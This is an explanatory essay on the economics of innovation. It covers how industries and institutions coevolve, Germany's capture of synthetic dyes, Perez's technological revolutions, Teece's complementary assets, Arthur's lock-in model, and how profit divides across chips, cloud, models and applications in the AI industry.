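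Nelson found that, within the same industry, countries differed least in the technology their firms used, more in how those firms were organised, and often most in the supporting institutions. A semiconductor plant looks much the same anywhere, but American venture capitalists financed new electronics and biotechnology firms on a scale that Japan and Germany did not match. In *Co-evolution of Industry Structure, Technology and Supporting Institutions*, Nelson (1995) proposed that a nation's advantage in an industry depends largely on how its institutions respond to the industry's birth and growth.

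Inventing a technology first is a less reliable advantage. French inventors were much more active than American ones in the early days of the car, but American firms won the market with Ford's Model T. In transistors, American firms were both the pioneers and the early winners. Success also depends on firms' own decisions, not only on institutions. Military contracts gave IBM experience with computers during the Korean War, but the company expected few commercial customers at the time. It later changed its mind and took large risks to win them.

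### Why support may not come, or may hold an industry back

Nelson rejects the assumption, made in early new institutional economics, that institutions adapt in the best way to new circumstances, perhaps after a delay. Under that assumption, if an industry would gain more from trained chemists than it costs to train them, someone would eventually set up the courses. But an industry's needs are not enough to predict which institutions it will get. Interest groups fight over government policy, and those who would pay for a change may have more influence than those who would gain from it. What a country can do next also depends on what it already has, since it is easier to expand a strong chemistry department than to start one.

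Generous support can also hold an industry back. American firms pioneered numerical control with defence money and used it for precise, complicated work such as aircraft parts. A much larger market then opened among manufacturers who wanted machines they could easily switch between jobs. Because American toolmakers were concentrating on defence buyers, they did not see this market clearly, and Japanese firms took it. The defence buyers' demands were unusual, which limited the advantage that scholars often see in having a rich and demanding customer.

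American computing avoided this trap. Integrated circuits in the 1970s and microprocessors in the 1980s let newcomers buy components that computer makers had once designed for themselves. IBM lost ground both times, but mostly to other American firms. The newcomers could raise venture capital, and antitrust pressure had helped push IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware, which made room for independent software companies. Support that newcomers can use seems to last longer than support tied to particular firms and customers, although two industries are weak evidence for a general rule.

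### How Germany took over synthetic dyes

The most thorough study of coevolution in a single industry concerns synthetic dyes. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an eighteen-year-old student at the Royal College of Chemistry in London, produced a purple dye while trying to make quinine, a medicine for malaria. He left college to sell it, against the advice of his professor, August Wilhelm Hofmann. Nobody sold the two main chemicals he needed, so he worked out how to make them in quantity, using iron vessels where chemists had used glass. By late 1858 his purple was fashionable in France.

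For about eight years British and French entrepreneurs led the new industry, and in 1863 Hofmann predicted that Britain would dominate it for decades. But by 1870 German firms had about 50 per cent of the world market, and by 1900 about 85 per cent. Other estimates of their share before the First World War range from 75 to 90 per cent, depending partly on whether they include German plants abroad. The market grew from 3,500 tons in 1871 to 162,000 tons in 1913. Murmann's *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2003) follows the industry in Britain, Germany and the United States from 1857 to 1914 to explain this reversal.

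Access to raw materials and customers does not explain why the dye makers of London and Manchester lost their lead to Germany. The dyes came from coal tar, and although Germany had plenty of coal, Britain and the United States were better supplied with raw materials. Both also had larger home markets. Britain had the world's largest cotton industry, whose dyers and printers were natural customers.

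Germany did have more organic chemists, but in the early years even the best had little idea why a molecule produced a particular colour. They tried one chemical after another on aniline, the substance from which Perkin had made his purple, and most of the important discoveries came from university laboratories. August Kekulé published his theory of the benzene ring, the structure these molecules are built around, in 1865. By about 1880 chemists understood enough to search for new dyes systematically, which gave a country with many university chemists a large advantage over one that relied on lucky amateurs. But German firms already had half the market in 1870, so the supply of chemists can explain only the later part of their rise.

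Patent law helps with the earlier part. Perkin had a British patent, which kept competitors away from his purple and earned him large profits. Germany had no effective patent protection for dyes until 1877, so anyone there could copy a British or French dye and try to make it more cheaply. Many did, as Murmann's count of firms up to 1914 shows:

| | Firms that entered | Firms that went out of business | Failure rate |
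|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 116 | 91 | 78% |
| Britain | 47 | 36 | 77% |
| United States | 35 | 25 | 71% |

A German firm was about as likely to fail as a British one, but Germany had more than twice as many start-ups. Competition was also fierce. The price of alizarin, a red dye, fell from 270 marks around 1870 to 9 marks in 1886, and firms that could not cut their costs had to close. Murmann thinks British patents also allowed inefficient firms to survive. The nearly equal failure rates offer little support for this, although they don't measure how long weak firms lasted.

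The German patent law of 1877 protected new processes for making dyes for fifteen years, just as chemists were learning to find such processes deliberately. Hoechst, BASF and AGFA, three of the surviving German firms, hired chemists whose only job was to look for new dyes. When these chemists succeeded, the firms hired more of them. This was the beginning of corporate research and development, and by the 1890s the laboratories of Bayer, Hoechst and BASF were discovering the vast majority of new dyes. Murmann doubts that Germany would have had so many strong firms if the same law had taken effect in 1858.

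Nelson was more sceptical about patents. He thought differences in corporate and patent law had "probably not much" effect on his seven industries, though he considered the question open. Murmann's evidence on dyes is better because he followed individual firms through the change in the law. He too ranks the universities first and patents second.

### Professors, firms and officials

A young German chemist typically worked in a professor's laboratory and then joined a dye firm. He might later move to a competitor or return to a university. These careers created a network through which firms heard about discoveries and promising students. Murmann mapped this network across the world and found that most of its members, and nearly all of its central figures, were German. Britain had benefited from it for a time. Hofmann, a German, taught in London for twenty years but left for a chair in Berlin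 in 1865. Heinrich Caro, another German, learned the dye business in Manchester before he became BASF's leading chemist.

The network also helped the industry to lobby, because it included senior officials as well as professors and manufacturers. Murmann describes campaigns over three kinds of policy:

- Patents. Professors helped to draft German patent law and appeared as expert witnesses in court. Hofmann's German Chemical Society asked for a law that would protect the process and not the dye itself, so that a competitor could still look for another way to make the same colour. Bayer's managers later pressed for changes that favoured large firms over foreign competitors and small German ones. In Britain the dye maker Ivan Levinstein campaigned for years to make foreign patent holders manufacture in the country. Parliament agreed in 1907, when Germany's lead was already enormous.
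- Science funding. German firms and professors worked together to get more support for chemistry from the state. Companies also gave money themselves, and paid much of the cost of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry, which opened in Berlin in 1912.
- Tariffs. German firms exported most of their dyes and had little need of protection at home. American dye makers wanted high duties on German dyes, but textile manufacturers wanted cheap dyes, and Congress reduced the duty in 1883.

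The British and American networks were smaller and looser, and their campaigns failed more often. British dye makers also faced stronger opposition from textile manufacturers, who were far more powerful than the dye makers, and from natural dye merchants, who had long-established organisations. Germany's textile industry was smaller relative to its economy, so a new industry could make itself heard more easily. Britain's large home market should have helped its dye makers, but it may have weakened them politically.

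### Winners and losers within each country

National institutions can't explain why 91 German firms failed while Bayer became a world leader. Murmann therefore compared a successful and an unsuccessful firm in each country:

| | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bayer | Jäger |
| Britain | Levinstein | Brooke, Simpson & Spiller |
| United States | Schoellkopf | American Aniline |

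In all three countries the winner had closer ties to the leading organic chemists, and Bayer's were the closest of all. Bayer also spent its profits on research, production and a large sales organisation, and it was the only one of the six to pass from family ownership to professional managers. Steady sales mattered because Bayer made many different dyes on the same equipment, which was economical only if the equipment was in constant use.

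Bayer also took a greater risk than Jäger, which remained a small specialist. Bayer nearly went out of business before its gamble on a new alizarin plant succeeded. This is weak evidence that taking risks helps firms grow, because Murmann chose the firms knowing how they had turned out, and a firm that made the same gamble and lost would be among the 91 failures. The finding about chemists is more convincing because it holds in all three countries, but firms that were already well run may have found it easier to attract good chemists.

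### The feedback loop

German dye firms used their growing wealth and standing to lobby successfully for better patent laws and more support for university chemistry. These changes gave the firms more chemists and better-protected inventions, which helped them sell more dyes and lobby even more effectively. This cycle could turn a small early lead into a very large one.

Murmann uses "coevolution" only where each side affects the other's ability to survive. One side may change what the other has to do to survive, as German legislators did in 1877 when they made copying a poor strategy. Or it may make the other better at what it already has to do, as universities did when they supplied firms with chemists. He is strict about this because two things can grow together without affecting each other. German universities and dye firms, for example, might both have grown simply because Germany was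 becoming richer.

To go from 50 to 85 per cent of the market in thirty years, German dye sales had to grow about 6 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. A fixed advantage, such as better universities that the dye industry had never influenced, would have been enough to produce this growth. Murmann therefore relies on the careers of chemists, manufacturers and officials to show that the industry and its supporting institutions influenced each other. His evidence for this is good, but how much each direction of influence contributed is much less certain, because he did not try to estimate it statistically and German university chemistry was already strong before Perkin made his dye.

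The loop left German firms vulnerable to some changes. During the First World War, Germany's enemies could no longer buy its dyes, so they built up their own industries. American companies then began to make organic chemicals from petroleum, with help from researchers at MIT. Nelson notes that German firms, which had built their success on coal, had trouble moving away from it.

### Winning an industry without overtaking Britain

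By Broadberry's estimates, German output per worker was still only about three-quarters of Britain's in 1911, largely because so many Germans worked on small farms. The dye industry was almost certainly less than 1 per cent of the German economy, too small to close the gap.

Murmann and Ding can therefore both be right. Murmann explains how one country captured a science-based industry, which took leading professors and their best students, while Ding explains how a country becomes more productive in most of its industries, which he thinks takes many ordinary engineers. German institutions were very good for the first purpose and probably better for the second than Ding's contrast with the United States suggests. On Broadberry's figures, German manufacturing had passed British manufacturing in productivity by 1911, although the German economy as a whole had not.

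### Perez's version for whole economies

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of innovation, extends the idea of coevolution to whole economies. In *Technology, Institutions and Economic Development*, Nelson (2012) counts her among the first of a small group who see the coevolution of technologies and institutions as the driving force of the last two centuries of development.

*Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of connected technologies, usually built around something that has become very cheap, such as coal, steel, oil or microchips. Each revolution also brings new ideas about how to run a business well, which Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm. The assembly line and the hierarchical corporation belonged to mass production, for example, while flexible international networks belong to computing. Competition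 forces firms to adopt the new methods. Public institutions face less pressure and typically follow twenty to thirty years later, so for a generation a country tries to govern new industries with old institutions.

This delay gives each revolution its shape. In the installation period financiers pour money into the new technology and governments mostly stand back. New industries and infrastructure spread quickly. Some people become very rich while others lose their jobs or watch their regions decline. The boom ends in a financial crisis, and recession and public anger push governments to rebuild their institutions, a step that Perez calls recomposition. If they do it well, a deployment period follows, in which the whole economy learns to use the technology and more people share the gains. Perez also calls this a golden age. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government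 in Unleashing Golden Ages*, gives these dates:

| Revolution | Start | Crisis and recession | Years from start to crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton machinery and canals | 1771 | 1793–97 | 22 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | 19 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | 15 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | 21 |
| Computing and telecommunications | 1971 | From 2007, with no end date | 36 |

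The fullest example of recomposition followed the crash of 1929. Perez thinks that resistance to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal prolonged the American depression, and that businesses accepted a larger role for government only after they had worked with it during the Second World War. The welfare state and wider home ownership then gave workers the means to buy the cars and appliances that factories could make cheaply. The richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income before the crash and about a third in the 1950s and 1960s.

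Recomposition can also go badly. Mass production worked under Nazi and Soviet rule as well as in democracies, and Perez does not think technology determines which kind of government will use it. More recently, in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she said that before each golden age, leading states gave innovation a clear direction, built a civil service able to manage it, restrained monopolies and finance, and spread the benefits through welfare, education and infrastructure.

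Perez's account, in which governments stand back at first, does not fit every industry. German states were paying for university chemistry before the dye industry began, and the American armed forces supported the computer from its early days. Perez could reply that the early computers were only forerunners of a revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971. But the American government also supported the internet, and did not hand it over to private companies until the 1990s, well into the installation period.

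### Whether the phases fit only in hindsight

Critics complain that Perez fits her phases to history in hindsight. Roehner (2003), reviewing her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, admired her attempt to trace one mechanism through several centuries. But he warned that five revolutions make a very small sample. A model with more than five adjustable parts can match five cases without explaining them, and most of her evidence was descriptive. He suggested enlarging the sample with revolutions in single industries, such as those that followed nylon and the jet airliner.

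An older doubt about all theories of this kind, raised by Rosenberg (2009) in *Technological innovation and long waves*, is that long swings in economic growth may be no more than the sum of random events. Perez herself came to distrust the traditional theory of regular upswings and downswings in output. She now studies how each set of technologies spreads through society, in what she calls great surges of development. Her theory therefore doesn't depend on finding regular waves in the growth figures, but it is harder to test because there is no single measure of how far a revolution has spread.

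The present revolution is the best test of the theory, because Perez described it before she knew how it would turn out. Her 2002 book placed the turning point at the collapse of internet shares in 2000, so Roehner wrote in 2003 that the world had already entered the first phase of deployment. Perez later extended the turning point to include the financial crisis of 2008, and in 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s, with the golden age still to come. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, used the same theory but suspected that the golden age was nearly over. He was not sure, but he pointed out that new products were reaching all their likely customers very quickly, and that large technology companies had more profits than they could invest well.

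By 2025 Perez was saying that both the installation period and the turning point had been the longest on record. The earlier turning points in her account lasted two to fourteen years, and this one had lasted eighteen. The delay does not refute her theory, since she holds that politics decides when a golden age begins and whether it comes at all, but a theory compatible with any delay is not much use for forecasting. Her claim that institutions adapt more slowly than firms is easier to defend and does not depend on the dates.

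### AI as part of the computing revolution

Perez does not regard AI as a new technological revolution. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, she argued that AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microchips, and that all three belong to a single revolution in the mechanisation of mental work. She compared AI to plastics, which spread into almost every industry midway through the age of mass production, displaced many skills and ruined several countries that had exported natural materials. She also compared it to electricity, which she places within the age of steel because generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. AI could still be a major technology under either comparison, since electricity changed factories as much as any invention in her table.

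Her argument from dependence is not decisive. Railways needed iron and cars needed cheap steel, both of which came from earlier revolutions, yet she counts steam and mass production as separate revolutions. Her argument from skills is better. People who know about chips, software and the internet can apply much of that knowledge to AI, and she treats such shared knowledge as one sign of a single revolution.

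The classification matters because her advice to governments depends on it. At the start of a revolution, she wants them to leave room for experiment while protecting people who lose their jobs. Halfway through, she wants them to regulate finance and the largest companies, and to steer investment towards social and environmental goals. The title of The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) suggests that her cycle also appeals to people who expect a crash in AI itself, but she does not think AI is beginning a cycle of its own. She thinks AI could still become the basis of the next revolution, in combination with biotechnology and new materials. Cheap steel did this after appearing in the 1860s, late in the age of railways.

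## How firms win by controlling what an invention needs

William Perkin earned enough from his purple dye to retire from business in 1874, at thirty-six. Most of the profit from synthetic dyes came later and went to firms such as Bayer. Coevolution helps to explain why those firms were German, but inventors in other industries have lost out in much the same way, sometimes to competitors in their own country. In 1986 David Teece offered a general explanation of which firms profit from an invention.

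### Copying, design and complementary assets

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revision of his 1986 article, starts with how easily competitors can copy an invention. Coca-Cola's secret formula is hard to copy, while anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a published method for solving planning problems. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical devices fairly well. For other inventions, competitors can often find a way around the patent at modest cost, or the inventor can't meet the legal standard for proving infringement. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how to make it.

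Timing matters too, because the inventor's design may not become the standard. De Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707. The early Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had staked too much money and reputation on it to change course. Boeing's design became the standard, and Douglas took second place.

Once a design has settled, the firms that make it need large factories, distributors and repair services. These are complementary assets, which Teece divides into three kinds:

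| Kind of asset | Who depends on whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Neither side depends on the other | Factories for running shoes, which use mostly ordinary equipment |
| Specialised | One side depends on the other | Lorries for container shipping, which can go back to carrying other loads |
| Cospecialised | Each depends on the other | Repair shops for Mazda's unusual rotary engine |

Firms can easily rent generic assets because many suppliers have them. Specialised and cospecialised assets are scarcer, because whoever builds one may lose the investment if the product fails. If five firms can make a new medical device but only one distributor can reach the hospitals, the distributor can make them compete until they earn little more than their costs. If instead one firm holds a strong patent and five distributors want to sell its device, that firm keeps most of the profit.

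An inventor with good legal protection can therefore license the invention, or hire whatever it needs. If the invention is easy to copy, Teece advises the inventor to own the scarce assets, provided it has the time and money. Many small firms have neither and must find a partner. Even Apple could not build a laser printer alone in the 1980s. It persuaded Canon to supply copier parts by agreeing in advance to pay for a certain number. In such deals, the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor.

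### EMI's body scanner

Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray readings into a picture of a slice through the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British electronics and record company EMI, developed it in the late 1960s. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973.

EMI's CT scanner was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and regular servicing. EMI had no network to provide them and was slow to see how much they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. They could also take EMI's scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric started taking orders for its own scanner in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Godfrey Hounsfield, who invented the scanner at EMI, shared a Nobel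 Prize in October 1979. In the same year, the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries, which later sold the scanner business to General Electric.

EMI was also unlucky. In 1977 the American government began to require official approval before hospitals could buy such expensive equipment, and the market shrank severely. But the rule applied to General Electric and Technicare as well, so it can't explain why they overtook EMI. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, and it went on receiving royalties, but its competitors took most of the profit.

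Teece chose EMI because it lost, and cases chosen for that reason do not show how often inventors fail. *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) names pioneers that kept their lead for decades, including Intel in microprocessors and Genentech in biotechnology.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which asset will matter. In the 1980s Teece treated the IBM personal computer, introduced in 1981, as a model success for a follower. Its technology was unremarkable, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. To save time, IBM had bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel. Other manufacturers bought the same parts and made compatible machines. Microsoft and Intel took much of the industry's profit, and IBM sold its personal computer business to Lenovo in 2005. Teece's theory explains this well in retrospect, because the operating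 system and the processor were the parts nobody could easily replace. Someone applying it in 1984 might well have chosen IBM's brand and sales force instead. Teece accepts in his later article that the scarce asset is not always easy to identify and may change over time.

### Chandler's managerial firms

The business historian Alfred Chandler put companies like General Electric at the centre of industrial history. In *The Visible Hand* (1977) and *Scale and Scope* (1990), he argued that the first firms to dominate modern industries had combined investments in plants large enough to cut unit costs, their own sales networks, and salaried managers to keep goods moving from the plants to the sales networks.

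The cigarette industry is one example. A skilled worker could roll about 3,000 cigarettes a day, while by the late 1880s James Bonsack's machine could make about 120,000. Bonsack leased his machines to several manufacturers. James Duke, who had negotiated especially good terms, soon had far more cigarettes than his existing customers would buy, so he advertised heavily and built a worldwide sales organisation. In Teece's terms, Duke's marketing and sales organisation were complementary assets to Bonsack's invention.

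*Organizing the Electronic Century* (2019) describes Chandler's view that a "supporting nexus" of specialised firms was crucial in electronics, but that large companies with many divisions did most of the work. In his account, those companies stayed ahead as long as they expanded into related products, and got into trouble when they bought unrelated businesses. The personal computer industry fits his account badly. Microsoft and Intel began as IBM's specialised suppliers and became more powerful than IBM in that market, so a supporting institution can become the dominant one.

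Two sociologists objected that Chandler's firms also needed favourable law. In *Socializing Capital* (1997), William Roy pointed out that before New Jersey changed its law in 1889, most American states did not let one corporation own shares in another. A few months after the change, Duke merged with his four main competitors and incorporated the new company, American Tobacco, in New Jersey. Neil Fligstein studied the largest American companies over a century in *The Transformation of Corporate Control* (1990) and found that they repeatedly changed strategy in response to the government. After Congress made buying a competitor harder in 1950, for instance, many firms bought businesses in other industries. Chandler treated such purchases as a mistake by managers, while Fligstein thought the law had encouraged them.

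Large plants are still efficient even if the objection is right. Duke's machines would have been cheaper than hand-rolling under any company law. But a low cost per cigarette alone can't explain why American Tobacco came to own nearly the whole industry before the Supreme Court ordered it to break up in 1911.

### Font libraries and the typesetting industry

EMI was a newcomer to medical equipment. Established firms face a different problem when a new technology makes their engineers' skills obsolete. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) examines how established makers of typesetting machines, which arrange text for printing, fared when this happened. It traces the industry's technical and competitive history from 1886 to 1990, using both statistics and interviews.

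The earliest machines cast letters from molten metal. Three later changes each required new skills. Study Smart's *Tripsas (1997): Unraveling the process of creative destruction*, a student summary, dates the changes to 1949, when machines began to print letters photographically; 1965, when they began to draw letters on a cathode-ray tube; and 1976, when they began to use lasers. *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008), a study of the same industry, traces all three to shifts in what customers wanted.

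*Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2013) reports Tripsas's finding that incumbents spent at least as much as the new firms but built worse machines each time. Their engineers kept designing around the previous technology. On technical grounds alone, newcomers should have replaced the incumbents three times, but according to the student summary they did so only once.

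Tripsas found that specialised complementary assets protected the incumbents. Of the three that stood out, only the font library, a manufacturer's collection of typefaces, kept its value throughout. A factory built for one kind of machine was little use for the next, and sales and service networks mattered less once offices began to buy typesetters. But printers still needed particular typefaces to match their earlier work, and a manufacturer's typefaces generally ran only on its own machines, so a newcomer could lose a sale even with a faster machine.

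The advantage lasted only as long as fonts depended on the machines. In the mid-1980s Adobe introduced PostScript, a computer language for describing pages. Typotheque's *New Faces* calls it the first software that let people design and distribute fonts independently of the printing equipment. By 1988 anyone with the right desktop software could make a font. A good font library was still valuable, and Adobe licensed typefaces from the old typesetting firm Linotype, but customers no longer had to buy a Linotype machine to use them.

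Tripsas studied one industry, and few products have anything quite like a font library. Her evidence is still stronger than a single case like EMI's, because she could follow the same kinds of firm through three changes and see which assets survived each one.

Wu and his colleagues argue that the same assets can also lead a firm to choose a less promising version of a new technology because it fits what the firm already has. Kodak invented the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s digital technology accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of its patents. But much of its effort went into products such as Photo CD, which stored pictures on a disc after the customer had taken them on film. Photo CD made use of Kodak's film factories and developing shops, but customers eventually wanted neither film nor developing. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. A new camera maker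 had no film business to protect, so it did not face the same temptation.

### How an early lead can lock a market in

Typesetting firms owned the assets that protected them. A product can also keep its lead even if no one controls such assets, as long as it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) made this idea famous. The model first appeared in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

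Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each earlier user of a technology makes it worth 1 unit more to the next buyer, perhaps because its makers have learned from experience:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who prefer A | 10 + earlier users of A | 6 + earlier users of B |
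| Buyers who prefer B | 6 + earlier users of A | 10 + earlier users of B |

At first everyone chooses their favourite. Suppose that by chance A gets 3 users ahead. A buyer who prefers B still chooses B, because A's lead adds only 3 to its value and the buyer likes B better by 4. At a lead of 4 this buyer is indifferent, and at a lead of 5 the buyer chooses A. Buyers who prefer A already choose it, so from then on every buyer chooses A and its lead can only grow.

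Until one technology is 5 ahead, each buyer moves the lead up or down by 1, like a running count of heads and tails. Each technology has an even chance of winning, and the market locks in after an average of 25 buyers (5 × 5), if indifferent buyers stay with their favourite. An observer who knew everything about the buyers except their order could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

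If each earlier user instead made a technology worth 1 unit less, as when demand for a popular technology raises the price of its materials, the market would stay split roughly in half, because both kinds of buyer would choose B whenever A got 5 ahead. Lock-in therefore depends on adoption making a technology more valuable, which Arthur did not think always happens. He expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market. Hydropower, for example, runs out of good dam sites.

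The model also shows why rescuing the loser late is expensive. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit wins back the buyers who prefer B when A leads by 5, but it takes more than 46 units when A leads by 50.

### Whether the worse technology often wins

Neither technology in this example is better overall. Arthur gave another example in which the first user gets a value of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and overtakes A once more than thirty people have adopted it. If each buyer looks only at the current value, everyone chooses A and nobody discovers how good B could become.

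Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often persist. Some of these choices were as good as any other, while some turned out badly in ways nobody could have known at the time. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option and had a workable way to reach it, and they think proven cases are very rare.

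Their main argument is that someone usually owns the better technology and can profit by promoting it. In Arthur's second example, if 100 people will eventually adopt, the owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 units attracting early users, and the owner of A only 1,450, so B's owner should win. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody could manipulate their prices. The argument is strongest for patented products with rich owners. It is weaker for open standards, or when the owner of the better technology is a small firm that can't borrow enough to pay the early users.

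The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Sony's Betamax had the early lead over VHS, although people often cite it as a better machine that lost because VHS had a small early lead. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and it had the American market almost to itself for two years. The two systems were technically very similar, but VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, they could record for four hours, twice as long as the latest Betamax. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, just under RCA's $1,000, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

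The QWERTY keyboard is a harder case. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with a poor layout because they trained on QWERTY machines and employers bought the machines typists knew. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak, and pointed to a 1956 government trial that found no advantage in it.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that QWERTY was very good for its original purpose. Early typewriters jammed when a typist struck two neighbouring metal arms in quick succession. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which is about 145,000 words long, would bring neighbouring arms together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This is good evidence that the layout was deliberate. Computers have no metal arms to jam, yet people still use QWERTY, so its survival looks like some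 kind of lock-in, even if the loss is small.

In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) complain that David and others now say their theory needs no empirical support while still claiming that it matters for policy. If so, the complaint is fair. But Liebowitz and Margolis use a strict test for failure, and much of their argument is about whether society loses, which is a separate question from who wins. If chance decides between two equally good technologies, buyers may lose nothing even though one company becomes rich and the other closes.

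### Inventions with too many uses for one owner

EMI needed one kind of service network for one product, but the inventor of a general-purpose technology would need assets in almost every industry. Teece argues in his 2018 article that such inventors usually keep only a tiny part of the value they create, and that the same is true for inventors of somewhat narrower technologies, which he calls enabling technologies.

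Pilkington, a family-owned British glassmaker, introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959. By 1962 the process cost over a third less than the older method for plate glass, and by 1974 about 75 per cent less. Pilkington had strong patents, but it could not build factories all over the world, so it licensed the process for 6 per cent of revenue. If a sheet of glass that once sold for £100 now sold for £40, the licensee would pay Pilkington £2.40 and the customer would save £60.

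A broad technology also weakens the inventor's position in negotiations, because licensees know that the inventor can't enter all their industries. Some of the uses may not exist yet. AT&T licensed the transistor widely and almost for free, apparently because it bought a lot of telephone equipment and wanted its suppliers to compete. It earned little from the transistor's uses outside telephones, and government regulation would have made it hard to earn more.

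Teece concludes that private firms will invest too little in such technologies unless governments help. His argument also fits Jeffrey Ding's theory, because the gains that inventors can't keep go to the technology's users.

In 2018 Teece classified AI as an enabling technology that might become a general-purpose one. Much of the software for deep learning, the method behind most current AI, was already free. He expected the advantage to go to firms with large amounts of good data and a distinctive product.

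### Where profit gathers in the AI industry

The AI industry has roughly four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a 2021 study, used a large survey, 37 interviews with executives and a review of 30 consulting projects to find out which firms did what. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent worked in most layers. They rented out computing power, offered tools for building AI, and used AI in their own search engines, shops and payment services. Improvements in AI both made their own products better and brought more customers to their clouds.

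The study also found a feedback loop like Arthur's, in which using an AI system can produce data that improves it. But the study came out before ChatGPT, when few companies' main business was selling access to a general-purpose model.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how profit divided in 2025. OpenAI did not publish accounts, and its figures come from press reports of what it told shareholders:

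| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, quarter to late October 2025 | $57.0 billion | Operating profit of $36.0 billion (63%) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, July to September 2025 | $33.0 billion | Operating profit of $11.4 billion (35%) |
| Models | OpenAI, January to June 2025 | $4.3 billion | Research and development alone cost $6.7 billion |

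This is roughly what Teece would expect. Few companies can design a leading AI chip, and developers have written software for Nvidia's since 2007, so switching is hard. The comparison is inexact, though, because Amazon's cloud does much besides AI, and some of Nvidia's profit came from a shortage that new suppliers could ease. OpenAI's research was partly an investment in future models, so its spending does not mean that the models already on sale lost money. The model developers' position is also the most likely to have changed since then.

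Applications are harder to measure because they include thousands of private companies and features inside older products. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, about half of their total spending on generative AI. Start-ups received 63 per cent of that money, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. Menlo invests in start-ups, so its estimate may favour them. Even so, it weakens the argument that incumbents will win because they already have the customers. Many of these start-ups, however, pay a large part of their revenue to model developers, which reduces their profit.

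Menlo's figures also suggest that business customers were not locked in to the first successful model developer. OpenAI's share of their spending on models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, but a change this large is unlikely to come only from how Menlo counted. A programmer can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. In Arthur's terms, earlier users of a model add little to its value for the next one. Nvidia's chips fit his theory better, because each programmer who writes software for them makes them more useful to others.

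### What cheap open-weight models change

An open-weight model makes a scarce asset close to generic. Suppose a company saves $100 by having a model answer a batch of customers' questions. If the only suitable model costs $60, the company keeps $40 and the developer gets the rest. If a downloadable model can do the job with $10 of computing, the company keeps $90. How long it can keep that much depends on its competitors. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, has hosts and guests that a newcomer can't easily attract, so it may keep much of the saving. A small firm that answers questions for other businesses would probably have to pass the saving on in lower prices.

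A company that uses a cheap model still has to pay for computing, so cheap models need not hurt chipmakers. Investors feared they would in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that had apparently cost little to train, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in one day. Yet Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to that October was 62 per cent higher than a year earlier. Models and chips are complements, and cheaper models can lead people to use so much more AI that they need more chips in total. This can't explain all of Nvidia's growth, because the largest developers were also buying chips to train bigger models.

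A firm may give a model away if it earns its money in another layer. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring it customers, much as cheap transistors helped AT&T. Google similarly let academics use TensorFlow, its software for building AI, for free and gained from their improvements, while companies paid for an enhanced version. Moonshot, whose open model Anysphere used as the base for its coding tool, has no large cloud business. Developers in that position need another source of income, which helps explain why some have begun to require separate licences from large commercial users.

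Developers of closed models can still charge high prices if their models are clearly better. Menlo estimated that open models' share of American businesses' use of AI fell from 19 to 11 per cent during 2025, even as downloads of Chinese models soared. Many companies evidently thought the best model was worth paying for, at least for difficult work. But a competitor can catch up within months, as Zhipu did in 2026, so several developers have moved into other layers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools that compete with Anysphere's, and Google designs its own chips and puts its models into Search and Android.

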